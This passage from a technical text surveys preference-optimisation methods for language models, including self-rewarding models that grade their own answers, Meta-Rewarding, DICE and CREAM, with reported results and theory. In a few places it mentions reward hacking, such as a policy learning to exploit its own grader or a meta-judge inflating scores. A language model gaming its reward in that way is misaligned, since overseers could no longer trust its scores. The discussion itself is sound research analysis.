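Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $P(y\succ\pi_{t-1}\mid x)$ is the answer's average win rate against the previous policy. The formula is the same as the update with a mixed reference, with the win rate in place of the reward. Because the opponent changes every round, each answer's win rate changes too, so the method needs new samples each round.

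Four methods from 2023 and 2024 approach such an equilibrium in different ways.

- Nash-MD, from Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind, compares the current policy's answers with those of a mixture of the policy and the reference. The "MD" stands for mirror descent. It uses a policy-gradient update instead of a DPO-type loss.
- Online IPO, from Calandriello and colleagues, samples both answers from the current policy and applies the IPO loss. IPO responds to an answer's average win rate, so when the opponent is the policy itself, training leads to the equilibrium of the KL-penalised game.
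- SPPO (self-play preference optimization) estimates each answer's win rate against several other samples. It then fits the answer's log-ratio to $\eta$ times the win rate minus one half, using a squared error. An answer that wins half the time should keep its old probability.
- DNO (direct Nash optimization) uses the win rate against the current policy as the reward in a DPO-like loss. In its practical version, it selects pairs with a clear gap in quality and trains on them with the previous policy as the reference, which makes it very close to iterative DPO with resets.

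Dropping the hidden score means labelling takes more computation. A reward model ranks eight answers with eight evaluations, while comparing every pair takes 28. *RLHF Workflow* tested both kinds of labeller, training each from the same Llama 3 model on the same data. On RewardBench, a set of comparisons with known answers, the pairwise model was right on 94.7 per cent of the reasoning items and the Bradley–Terry model on 86.4 per cent. Their scores on the chat and safety items were within two points of each other. The developers still chose the Bradley–Terry model for training, partly because it needed less computation and partly because a single score made it easy to subtract a penalty for length.

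## Self-rewarding models: the model grades its own answers

In most iterative DPO recipes, the policy changes every round while the labeller stays the same. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) removed the separate labeller. One language model writes the answers, grades them and trains on the resulting preference pairs, so the labeller changes whenever the policy does.

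Their reason is that a reward model trained on human comparisons is limited by the number and quality of those comparisons, and it doesn't improve while the policy trains. In slides for a conference talk, Yuan and colleagues add that people find answers harder to compare as models write longer and more expert ones. By 2024, researchers knew that models keep improving if someone supplies good judgements of their latest answers, as Llama 2's annotators did every week, and they were already using GPT-4 to judge other models' answers. Self-rewarding combines this repeated feedback with the use of a language model as the judge.

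Grading can be treated as an instruction-following task. The prompt contains a question, an answer and a marking scheme, and the model replies with a score. Getting better at following instructions might therefore also make the model a better grader, which would produce better training pairs for the next round.

### Teaching the model to grade

Yuan and colleagues started with Llama 2 70B, a pretrained model from 2023. Their initial training data came from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people wrote and ranked the answers. They used 3,200 of its English instructions, each with its top-ranked answer, for ordinary SFT.

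They also needed examples of grading, but Open Assistant contains only rankings, without scores or written reasons. They therefore fine-tuned a model on the 3,200 instructions and had it grade the ranked answers, writing a short justification and a score out of 5 for each. They kept its gradings only if the scores put the answers in the same order as the human ranking. For example, if people ranked three answers A, B, C, scores of 5, 3 and 2 would pass but 3, 4 and 2 would fail. Many answers scored 4, so they also dropped some examples with that score. This left 1,630 examples for training and 541 for testing.

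The filtering amounts to rejection-sampling fine-tuning applied to grading, with the model's gradings checked against human rankings. In one example from the paper, a contributor answers the question "Who are you?" by saying they are a human pretending to be an assistant. The model gives the answer one point out of five, for relevance.

The grading prompt adds up points, one for each of these criteria:

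1. The answer is relevant and gives some information.
2. It covers a substantial part of the question.
3. It answers the basic elements of the question in a useful way.
4. It is clearly written from an AI assistant's perspective and is well organised.
5. It is expert, engaging and tailored to the question.

Yuan and colleagues first tried an older prompt that described five levels of quality and had the model choose one. The same SFT model ranked pairs of answers in the same order as humans 26.6 per cent of the time with the older prompt and 65.1 per cent with the additive prompt. They think that adding up points helps because it splits the judgement into smaller parts. None of the five points depends directly on whether the answer is true.

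### One round

After this initial training, each round works as follows.

1. A separate model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts in the style of eight examples. Filters remove near-duplicates and unsuitable prompts.
2. The current policy writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same policy grades each answer three times, and the three scores are averaged because single gradings vary.
4. The answer with the highest average becomes the chosen one and the answer with the lowest becomes the rejected one. If the two averages are equal, the prompt yields no pair.
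5. The policy trains on the pairs with the DPO loss, with $\beta=0.1$.

The paper numbers the successive models from $M_0$ to $M_3$.

| Model | Starts from | Loss | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| $M_0$ | – | – | Pretraining only |
| $M_1$ | $M_0$ | SFT | 3,200 instructions and 1,630 grading examples |
| $M_2$ | $M_1$ | DPO | 3,964 pairs written and graded by $M_1$ |
| $M_3$ | $M_2$ | DPO | 6,942 pairs written and graded by $M_2$ |

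Yuan and colleagues call this three iterations, but the first is ordinary SFT on human data. Only $M_2$ and $M_3$ come from self-rewarding.

According to the conference version of the paper, Yuan and colleagues used about 5,000 new prompts to train $M_2$ and 15,000 different ones to train $M_3$. The share of prompts that yielded a pair therefore fell from about 79 to 46 per cent. They don't explain the drop, but more ties may have contributed. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a follow-up that also trains the model's grading, reports that the five-point scale often produces ties and that scores move towards the maximum during training.

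### From twelve grades to one pair

Suppose the prompt is "How can I see Paris in one day?" and the policy's four answers receive these invented grades.

| Answer | Three gradings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A: a timed route with metro stops | 5, 4, 4 | 4.33 |
| B: a list of five sights | 4, 4, 3 | 3.67 |
| C: a long description of one sight | 3, 4, 3 | 3.33 |
| D: advice to stay for a week | 2, 2, 3 | 2.33 |

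Answer A becomes the chosen answer and D the rejected one, while B and C go unused. DPO uses only which answer won, so the pair would count just as much if D had scored 3.00. If the four answers to another prompt each average 4.00, the highest and lowest scores are equal, so that prompt yields no pair.

This rule removes only exact ties. Suppose four answers are equally good, and each grading independently gives 4 with a probability of 80 per cent, and 3 or 5 with a probability of 10 per cent each. If each answer's score is the average of three gradings, all four scores are equal only about 10 per cent of the time. In the other 90 per cent, the prompt yields a pair whose label is due to chance. Averaging three gradings makes real differences easier to detect, but it also makes exact ties rarer. With a single grading per answer, the rule would remove 41 per cent of these prompts.

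One of the training pairs in the paper looks like such a case. Both answers give the same eight tips for taking photos with a smartphone, in nearly the same order and words. The chosen answer names some editing apps and ends with a sentence of general encouragement.

### Win rates

The main benchmark was AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 prompts. The November 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo writes the baseline answers and also acts as judge. The win rate against it rose from 9.94 per cent for $M_1$ to 15.38 for $M_2$ and 20.44 for $M_3$. $M_3$ scored higher than Claude 2 (17.19), Gemini Pro (16.85) and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 (15.76). The conference version of the paper adds a fourth model, which reached 22.97 per cent. Each gain was smaller than the one before (5.44, 5.06 and 2.53 points), and Yuan and colleagues expect the gains to stop eventually.

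These results are now dated. Lambert's 2026 lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* lists AlpacaEval among the standard tests of the "chat era" of 2022 and 2023. Developers have since moved on to testing models on hard reasoning problems, and then on long professional tasks carried out by agents.

Yuan and colleagues also used GPT-4 to compare their models' answers in pairs on 256 other prompts. GPT-4 was given each pair in both orders, and the pair counted as a tie if the verdict changed. The SFT baseline is the model trained only on the 3,200 instructions.

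| Comparison | First wins | Tie | Second wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| $M_1$ against SFT baseline | 30.5% | 38.6% | 30.9% |
| $M_2$ against SFT baseline | 49.2% | 36.3% | 14.5% |
| $M_3$ against SFT baseline | 62.5% | 27.7% | 9.8% |
| $M_2$ against $M_1$ | 55.5% | 32.8% | 11.7% |
| $M_3$ against $M_2$ | 47.7% | 39.8% | 12.5% |

The first row shows that learning to grade did not make the model's ordinary answers worse. The other rows show a clear gain from each round of self-rewarding. In a blind human evaluation, later models also had a larger advantage over the baseline, but the evaluation used only 50 prompts and the judges were the paper's own authors.

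The AlpacaEval win rate didn't improve on mathematics and logical reasoning. Accuracy on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, fell slightly, from 60.3 per cent for $M_1$ to 59.3 for $M_2$ and 57.7 for $M_3$. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 marks out of 10, the overall score rose from 6.78 to 7.25. The reasoning score rose from 4.35 to 4.80 but stayed below the SFT baseline's 5.30.

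Yuan and colleagues conclude that the training mainly helps the model make better use of knowledge it already has. They also note that the Open Assistant prompts contain few reasoning tasks. The grader may be another cause, since a model that makes a calculation error may well miss the same error when grading its answer. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also describes existing self-rewarding methods as weak in mathematics, and has the model judge individual reasoning steps instead.

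### Longer answers

The answers also became much longer, averaging 1,092 characters on AlpacaEval for $M_1$, 1,552 for $M_2$ and 2,552 for $M_3$. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the added length may have contributed to the higher win rates.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed a few months later that the benchmark was very sensitive to length. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9 per cent when it was told to be concise and 64.3 per cent when it was told to give as much detail as possible. The paper's correction fits a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the prompt, then sets the difference in length to zero. This changed the two win rates to 41.9 and 51.6 per cent.

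The correction raised Claude 2's win rate to 28.2 per cent and the June 2023 GPT-4's to 30.2 per cent. $M_3$ had beaten both models before the correction, but their answers were only about 1,100 characters long, less than half the length of $M_3$'s. Two other models, with answers of about 2,500 to 2,600 characters, lost between 3 and 5 points. $M_3$ would have had to gain nearly 8 points to match Claude 2, so its lead over Claude 2 and GPT-4 was probably due to length.

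Longer answers may not explain the whole improvement. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* re-runs the self-rewarding recipe on Llama 3 8B Instruct, with a rule that favours the shorter of two answers with similar scores. Over four rounds, the length-controlled win rate rose from 25.5 to 35.5 per cent, while average length stayed close to 2,000 characters.

### Did the grader improve?

Yuan and colleagues tested each model's grading on human-ranked answers from Open Assistant that they had kept out of training.

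| Measure | SFT baseline | $M_1$ | $M_2$ | $M_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of answers in the human order | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Prompts with all answers in the human order | 10.1% | 13.1% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Rank correlation with the human order (Spearman) | 0.253 | 0.279 | 0.331 | 0.349 |
| Answers graded 5 that people ranked first | 39.6% | 41.5% | 44.3% | 43.2% |

Most of the improvement in pairwise accuracy came from human data. Adding the 1,630 filtered grading examples raised accuracy by 13.6 points, and the two rounds of self-rewarding together added 3.0. Those rounds improved the model's grading even though the self-generated pairs contained ordinary answers and no gradings. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model became better at following instructions in general, including the instruction to grade.

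However, 3 points is a small change on a test set of this size. The 541 test answers belong to about 190 prompts and form roughly 500 pairs, so each accuracy figure has a standard error of nearly 2 points. The comparison is somewhat more precise than that because every model was tested on the same pairs, and the rank correlation also rose. But the increase from 13.1 to 14.3 per cent in the second row is a difference of only about two prompts.

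The test also used answers written by people, whereas during training the model grades its own. In the re-run on Llama 3 8B, the model ranked pairs of model-written answers that GPT-4 had already compared, and its agreement with GPT-4 did not improve steadily over the four rounds.

Even if grading did improve, it's unclear how much this helped the policy. $M_3$ was trained with fresh answers, more prompts and a slightly better grader than $M_2$. The paper doesn't report a run in which $M_1$ grades $M_2$'s answers in place of $M_2$, which would isolate the grader's effect. The progress from $M_2$ to $M_3$ could therefore be what iterative DPO would achieve with a fixed labeller of about the same quality.

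### Two comparisons within the method

Yuan and colleagues also tried training without rejected answers. They added 11,254 self-generated answers that had scored a perfect 5 to the original instructions and ran SFT. The resulting model won 29 per cent of comparisons with the SFT baseline and lost 30 per cent. They found no setting where this approach helped.

The contrast between good and bad answers was therefore essential here, although RAFT and ReST-EM improved their models by imitation alone. The difference may come from how the answers were filtered. Those methods used a trained reward model or an automatic check, while a coarse five-point grade may let through many answers typical of what the model already writes, and imitating those changes the policy very little.

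The other comparison left out the 1,630 grading examples and started the loop from the SFT baseline. This model did not always give its score in the required format, and when it did, the score was usually 4. From the same number of prompts, the two rounds produced 541 and 429 usable pairs, instead of 3,964 and 6,942. The resulting models still improved on the SFT baseline but performed much worse than $M_2$ and $M_3$. Because both the number of pairs and the quality of the grading changed, the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

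### What came from outside the loop

The model wrote and graded its own answers, but several other parts of the experiment depended on people or other models.

- **Initial data.** People wrote the 3,200 answers and made the rankings that decided which grading examples to keep.
- **Marking scheme.** The researchers chose the grading prompt after comparing its results with human rankings.
- **New prompts.** Llama 2-Chat 70B wrote them all. Meta had trained that model on a very large set of human comparisons, though here it supplied only questions.
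- **Checkpoints.** During DPO training, the researchers saved the model every 200 steps. Claude 2, an Anthropic model, compared its answers to 253 validation prompts with those from the previous checkpoint, and these comparisons decided when to stop.
- **Evaluation.** GPT-4 judged AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and the direct comparisons.

The prompts would be the easiest of these to bring into the loop. In a small test, $M_1$, $M_2$ and $M_3$ all wrote new instructions in 30 out of 30 attempts, although $M_2$ and $M_3$ tended to answer them too.

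Claude 2's role matters more for the claim of self-improvement. It labelled no training pairs, but its judgements determined when to stop training, which could end a round before the policy learned to exploit its own grader. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if the model's own grades also determined when to stop.

### Beyond human feedback?

Yuan and colleagues open their paper by claiming that superhuman agents will need superhuman feedback. They hope that a grader that improves along with the policy could eventually surpass one trained only on human preferences. They call their results preliminary and list longer training, other models, reward hacking and safety as open questions. Their reward did not explicitly cover safety.

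The experiments show only that a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023, given a few thousand human examples, could produce preference pairs good enough to improve its general answers for two or three rounds, with shrinking gains. The grading test could not have shown a grader surpassing people, because it counted the human ranking as correct, so a grader with better judgement than the annotators would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them.

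Self-rewarding has worked less well on smaller models. *CREAM* (2024) reports unsatisfactory results for the standard method on models of about 7 billion parameters, especially with Llama 2. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), the length-controlled win rate of a Llama 3 8B model that judged its own answers fell from 21.8 per cent in the second round to 16.9 per cent in the third. That experiment reused the same prompts in every round, which may have contributed to the decline.

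## Why self-grading stalls, and methods that train or correct the grader

After its initial SFT, the original self-rewarding procedure trains only on pairs of ordinary answers, so any improvement in grading is a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* re-ran the procedure on Llama 3 8B Instruct. The grader agreed with GPT-4 on 56.5 per cent of 170 pairs after the first round and 53.0 per cent after the fourth, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

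Meanwhile the answers improve, and their scores cluster near the top of a five-point scale. If the average score is 4.7, a perfect answer scores only 0.3 above average. The chosen and rejected answers also become more similar, because one policy writes both and training makes its answers less varied. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini to score the pairs from a self-rewarding run on Llama 3.1 8B. The score gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank to about a ninth of its original size.

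The DPO gradient for a single pair shows why this slows training:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

If the two answers are nearly the same, raising the probability of one and lowering the probability of the other almost cancel. Wang and colleagues prove that the size of the term in square brackets is at most a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the two answers. The proof assumes a smooth one-to-one mapping between answers and representations, which text doesn't strictly have, so it helps explain the effect but doesn't fully establish it for text. Their self-rewarding run was still improving in its fourth round, so the signal had weakened but not vanished.

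Errors that the model makes both as writer and as grader are harder to deal with. The Louvre is closed on Tuesdays, but a model that has learned otherwise may include it in a Tuesday itinerary and then give that itinerary full marks. Averaging more gradings reduces random variation but doesn't remove this error, because every grading contains it. If the model gives a lower score to an itinerary that schedules the Louvre for another day, the resulting preference pair trains it to repeat the error.

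### Grading the gradings

Meta-Rewarding, introduced in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, trains a single model both to write answers and to grade them. The model writes answers, grades them, and then compares its own gradings. One round works as follows.

1. The policy writes seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and grades each answer 11 times.
2. A high-scoring and a low-scoring answer form an ordinary preference pair, with a rule that favours shorter answers when scores are close.
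3. For each prompt, the algorithm also finds the answer whose 11 scores vary most, where the grader is least certain.
4. The model, now acting as "meta-judge", reads two gradings of that answer and decides which follows the marking scheme more accurately. It compares all the gradings in this way, in both orders.
5. A Bradley–Terry fit turns the wins into one score per grading. The best and worst gradings form a second preference pair.
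6. DPO trains the model on both kinds of pair.

Eleven gradings make 55 pairs, so step 4 takes up to 110 comparisons per prompt.

After four rounds, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 39.4 per cent, against 35.5 for self-rewarding with the same length rule. Most of that difference appeared in the last round, since the two methods scored 35.5 and 34.9 after three. On Arena-Hard the final scores were 29.1 and 27.3, each with a margin of error of about two points.

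The evidence that the grader improved is weak. After training, its agreement with GPT-4 was 57.4 per cent, compared with 53.0 for plain self-rewarding, but the original Llama model had scored 56.0. With 170 pairs, the standard error of each score is nearly 4 points. In a second test, where each grader picked the best and worst of seven answers and GPT-4 checked the choice, the two methods scored nearly the same, at 64.5 and 64.4 per cent.

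The meta-judge also became biased after one round of training. It chose the grading with the higher score 98 per cent of the time, up from 63. When the scores were equal, it chose whichever grading came first 88 per cent of the time, up from 48. Learning from these choices raised the grader's average score for the original model's answers from 4.1 to over 4.7 in two rounds. The grader also began to give scores such as 4.75, which the marking scheme doesn't allow, although they separate good answers more finely.

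The developers trained the grader only in the first two rounds, and they say the remaining position bias held back further improvement. The meta-judge also had the same problem as the grader, because nothing outside the model checked its judgments.

### Comparing single steps in mathematics

*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* has the model compare two candidates for the next step instead of scoring a whole solution, because long solutions are hard to score consistently. In a test with GPT-4o as the grader, step comparisons agreed with human judgement 88 per cent of the time, and scores for whole solutions agreed 32 per cent of the time.

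The policy generates six candidates for each step and compares them with one another. The candidate with the most wins becomes the next line of the solution, and it also forms a preference pair with the candidate that has the fewest. If all six tie, the search goes back one step. DPO then trains on these pairs with the problem and the earlier steps in the prompt, so the loss applies only where the two solutions diverge.

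The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, before and after three rounds of self-rewarding on Qwen2.5-Math models.

| Model and grading | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, whole solutions | 51.9% | 53.1% |
| 7B, single steps | 51.3% | 55.7% |
| 72B, whole solutions | 57.1% | 55.8% |
| 72B, single steps | 55.9% | 60.6% |

These averages give small tests a lot of weight. About four fifths of the 72B model's gain comes from three more correct answers on AIME 2024 and five more on AMC 2023. The 7B model's rise on MATH, from 69.5 to 73.3 per cent, is firmer evidence.

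The policy improved although the grader did not. On 500 held-out step comparisons, the 7B grader's accuracy went from 92.8 to 92.2 per cent over the three rounds, and the 72B grader's began and ended at 95.6. Before any fine-tuning, the same models had scored 57.2 and 73.4 per cent. They learned to grade from about 4,200 examples labelled by much stronger outside sources. A reward model trained on PRM800K, a public set of labelled reasoning steps, selected the pairs, OpenAI's o1 wrote the verdicts and explanations, and the developers kept only the examples on which the two agreed. The loop then ran without further labels.

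### DPO's log-ratio as the score

A model trained with DPO already contains a second grader, its implicit reward, which needs no grading prompt. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* uses it in a method called DICE. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the algorithm scores them in round $t$ by

$$s_t(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{t-2}(y\mid x)}-\alpha|y|$$

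Here $\pi_{t-1}$ is the current policy, $\pi_{t-2}$ is the reference from its last training run, and $|y|$ is the answer's length in characters. The algorithm sets $\alpha$ so that chosen and rejected answers have nearly the same average length. It also mixes in pairs from the preference dataset used for the original DPO training, because the implicit reward is imperfect. The best share of these pairs was half for Zephyr, a 7B model, and a tenth for a Llama 3 8B model.

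The log-ratio shows which answers the original DPO training made more likely, so it applies the dataset's preferences to new answers. On 500 pairs of Zephyr's own answers, it agreed with GPT-4o 69.8 per cent of the time, compared with 62.4 per cent for a separate reward model trained on the same data. Zhang, Zhou and Cai found the reverse with their small Pythia models, so neither kind of grader is better in every setting.

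DICE beat a version with prompted grades, but its gains lasted only two rounds. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 18.2% | 25.1% | 27.6% | 20.6% |
| Zephyr 7B | 12.7% | 19.0% | 20.7% | 14.0% |

The reused prompts may again be part of the cause, but the algebra suggests another. Leave out the length penalty and the old pairs, and suppose that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with reward $s_t$ and that each round fits perfectly. Then, as with any reset reference, $\pi_t$ is proportional to $\pi_{t-1}\exp(s_t/\beta)$, and the next round's score is

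$$s_{t+1}(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_t(y\mid x)}{\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)}=s_t(x,y)+\text{a constant for each prompt}$$

The constant doesn't affect the ranking, so every round applies the same reward again. The policy keeps moving in the direction of its first DPO training, any errors in that reward build up, and no round adds anything to correct them. This may help at first if the original training stopped short of the best point, but later rounds overshoot it.

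### Softening the labels

*CREAM* (short for consistency-regularised self-rewarding) addresses pairs of equally good answers, where any label is arbitrary. It also uses a log-ratio as the score, since its 7B-class models got worse in the very first round when trained on their own prompted grades. The current model and the previous round's model each rank five answers to a prompt, which gives ten pairs. If the two models put eight of those pairs in the same order, the consistency rate $C$ is 0.8. Training then combines each label with its reverse:

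$$\mathcal{L}=C\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w\succ y_l)+(1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_l\succ y_w)$$

For a single pair, this loss is lowest when $\sigma(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l))=C$, so the optimal gap between the implicit rewards is $\log\frac{C}{1-C}$. This gap is 1.39 for $C=0.8$ and zero for $C=0.5$, whereas the ordinary DPO loss keeps decreasing as the gap widens.

In the algorithm, however, $C$ is an average over all prompts, so the method softens the labels of clear-cut and arbitrary pairs equally. It lowers confidence in every label without identifying which ones are wrong.

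The next table gives average accuracy on five reasoning and question-answering benchmarks after two rounds. The external labeller is a trained reward model that also had access to the correct answers for the training questions.

| Method | Llama 3 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 80.2% | 49.4% |
| Plain self-rewarding | 80.7% | 40.1% |
| CREAM with a hand-tuned fixed rate | 81.3% | 50.0% |
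| CREAM | 83.4% | 50.5% |
| External labeller | 82.1% | 59.4% |

On Llama 2, CREAM prevented a loss of 9 points but added only about 1 point to the SFT model, while the external labeller added 10. Most of CREAM's benefit came simply from softening the labels, since softening them at a fixed rate did nearly as well. On Llama 3, a stronger model, CREAM finished ahead of the external labeller, whose model got worse in the second round.

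Consistency is an imperfect guide to accuracy, because a model that repeats the Louvre mistake every round is consistent but wrong. Under CREAM, the consistency rate between successive Llama 3 models rose from 0.73 to 0.92, yet ranking accuracy never exceeded 70 per cent. Softer labels also change the model less, which alone makes successive rankings more alike.

### Rejected answers from the past, chosen answers from the future

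Wang and colleagues keep the chosen and rejected answers different by having different versions of the model write them. In the first of each round's two phases, the current and initial models each write seven answers to each prompt, and the current model grades all 14. The current model's highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one, and the lowest-scoring of the 14, which will often be from the initial model, becomes the rejected one. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model.

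In the second phase, the future model writes seven more answers. The best of them replaces the chosen answer if it scores higher. The current model then trains on the upgraded pairs, after which the future model is no longer needed.

On Llama 3.1 8B, two rounds of this method raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 to 27.9 per cent, against 19.9 for four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding with similar compute. Four rounds with old rejected answers but no future model reached 25.7, so the old answers account for most of the gain. The advantage was smaller on Llama 3.1 70B (38.7 against 35.6 per cent) and almost zero on a 3B model (3.41 against 3.37).

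This is some evidence against the view that fresher data is always better, because the rejected answers came from an increasingly outdated policy. Pairs with older rejected answers contain less information about the policy's current faults, but their labels are more likely to be right.

The method doesn't improve the grader. When Wang and colleagues replaced self-grading with AutoJ-13B, a separate judge model, both their method and ordinary self-rewarding did clearly better. With the smaller AutoJ-6B, results were about the same as with self-grading.

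### When the grader changes with the policy

The case for self-rewarding was that a grader that shares the policy's weights could improve along with it. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, tested what happens when the grader's labels are unreliable. They measured how often a model's labels for its own current answers matched GPT-5's. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B for safety, flipping a controlled share of the correct labels to lower this agreement. The table measures quality by the average reward GPT-5 gave the answers, and this average started at 89.9 per cent.

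| Agreement with GPT-5 at the start | Change in quality after three rounds |
|---|---|
| 84.8% (labels unaltered) | +2.3 points |
| 80.6% | +0.3 points |
| 72.1% | −13.3 points |
| 17.0% | −78.3 points |

The point at which improvement turned into decline was different for Llama 3.2 3B, so 80 per cent is not a general threshold.

A second experiment tested how much of the harm came from bad labels and how much from a changing grader. Two runs shared the same first update, after which one froze the grader and the other let it keep changing with the policy. At 72.1 per cent initial agreement, quality fell by another 12.8 points with the changing grader and 0.1 points with the frozen one. At 17.0 per cent, the further losses were 48.8 and 6.0 points. Most of the later damage therefore came from feedback between the model's roles as policy and grader.

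The same feedback may help when the labels are good. With unaltered labels, agreement with GPT-5 rose from 84.8 to 91.1 per cent. But Zhu and colleagues measure agreement on the policy's current answers, so it can also rise because those answers have become easier to judge.

Some recent work adds a small amount of outside information instead. *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (2026) describes purely self-generated signals as often unstable. Its method treats one answer from a stronger teacher model as a trusted good example, which the small model sees when it judges its own candidates.

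### Where improvement can come from

A model that trains only on its own outputs and its own scores cannot gain information it never had. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, accept this and explain the gains in terms of computation. A model may be able to recognise a good answer that it seldom writes. Training can then make such answers likely, a process they call sharpening, so that the model no longer has to search for them among many samples.

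Their theory uses the simplest possible self-reward, the log-probability that the original model gives to an answer. Computing this for a given answer is easy, but finding the most probable of all answers is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method is known for the worst cases. With $r=\log\pi_{\text{base}}$, the ideal policy for the KL-penalised objective becomes

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\log\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)/\beta\big)=\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{1+1/\beta}$$

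Training raises every probability to a power and rescales the results, so answers that were already likely become more likely. With $\beta=1$ the power is 2, and three answers with probabilities of 40, 35 and 25 per cent change to 46.4, 35.5 and 18.1 per cent.

This helps only if probable answers tend to be good. Huang and colleagues tested this by drawing 50 answers per question from seven models on six tasks and keeping the one with the highest log-probability. Their method often beat greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step. On MATH, correct solutions from Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, were noticeably more probable than incorrect ones. Fine-tuning some of the models on the selected answers also improved their performance.

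Like rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the SFT form of sharpening depends on coverage, because the model can imitate the best answers only if they appear in the samples. Huang and colleagues prove that a DPO-type method can avoid this requirement by deliberately exploring unusual answers.

Sharpening is probably not the only source of the gains reported for self-rewarding, because most of the experiments also use outside information. The original procedure uses human rankings, process-based self-rewarding uses o1's judgments, and DICE uses a public preference dataset. The loop then applies what the model learned from those labels to new prompts.

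### A guarantee for repeated rounds

Huang and colleagues analyse a single round of training, and *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to many rounds. The reward is again the model's own log-probability, now recalculated from the current policy each round. The paper does not analyse prompted grades, which Yuan and colleagues used. This difference matters because each extra token lowers an answer's log-probability, so the log-probability reward tends to favour short answers, while the answers of Yuan and colleagues' models more than doubled in length.

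Let $y_t^*(x)$ be the single most probable answer after round $t$. Fu and colleagues measure how unsure a model is with $\kappa_t$, the average of $1/\pi_t(y_t^*(x)\mid x)$ over prompts. If the top answer always has a probability of 1 per cent, $\kappa_t$ is 100. They first show that one round can fail. In the worst case, after one round with $n$ samples, the top answer still has a probability of at most one half on a share of prompts of at least order $\sqrt{\kappa_0/n}$, ignoring a factor that depends on the size of the model class.

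Their main theorem covers $T$ rounds with $n$ samples each. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it bounds the share of prompts on which the top answer has a probability of at most $1-\delta$:

$$\Pr_x\big[\pi_T(y_T^*\mid x)\le 1-\delta\big]\;\lesssim\;\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}}+q^{\,T-1}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\,\right],\qquad q=\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-1/2}$$

The theorem assumes that the model class contains the ideal policy and that the KL penalty is weak. The constant $c$ is the top answer's lowest probability across all prompts and rounds, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top answer and the runner-up. Both must be above zero. Fu and colleagues emphasise the second term in the bracket, which shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, and conclude that repeated training overcomes a poor start.

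The paper's definitions weaken that conclusion. Since $c$ is a minimum over all rounds, including the start, $\kappa_0$ is at most $1/c$. The second term is therefore never larger than the first, so further rounds can improve the bound by at most a factor of two.

The constant $c$ is also tiny for answers of realistic length. If the most probable answer has 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, its total probability is about 7 in 10 billion. Unless the gap $\gamma$ is very large, $n$ would have to exceed roughly 1.4 billion for the bound to fall below 1 and rule anything out.

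Even if the bound were tight, the theorem would show only that the model concentrates its probability on the answer it already favours. The earlier example shows how this happens if we continue it with $\beta=1$ and update both the reward and the reference each round.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40.0% | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| Round 1 | 46.4% | 35.5% | 18.1% |
| Round 2 | 57.5% | 33.7% | 8.8% |
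| Round 3 | 73.2% | 25.1% | 1.7% |

The calculation does not depend on which answer is true or which one people prefer. If A wrongly sends the tourist to the Louvre on a Tuesday, when it is closed, and B does not, A still rises to 73 per cent. A model that gave the same useless reply to every prompt with complete certainty would have $\kappa_t=1$, the best possible value.

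## Arguments for why on-policy data should help

In experiments by Zhang, Zhou and Cai, iterative DPO beat offline DPO. This was puzzling because the reward model in iterative DPO was trained on the same comparisons that offline DPO used, so the new answers added no human judgement.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury et al., 2025) states this puzzle as a theorem. Reward modelling and DPO both minimise the Bradley–Terry loss, the first over scores $r$ and the second over implicit rewards $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. If both searches cover the same set of reward functions, they find the same best-fitting reward $\hat r$. The policy that maximises $\hat r$ minus the KL penalty is the one whose implicit reward is $\hat r$, which DPO has already found. With perfect optimisation, training a reward model and then optimising a policy against it therefore gives the same policy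 as DPO, however few comparisons there are and whatever answers they contain.

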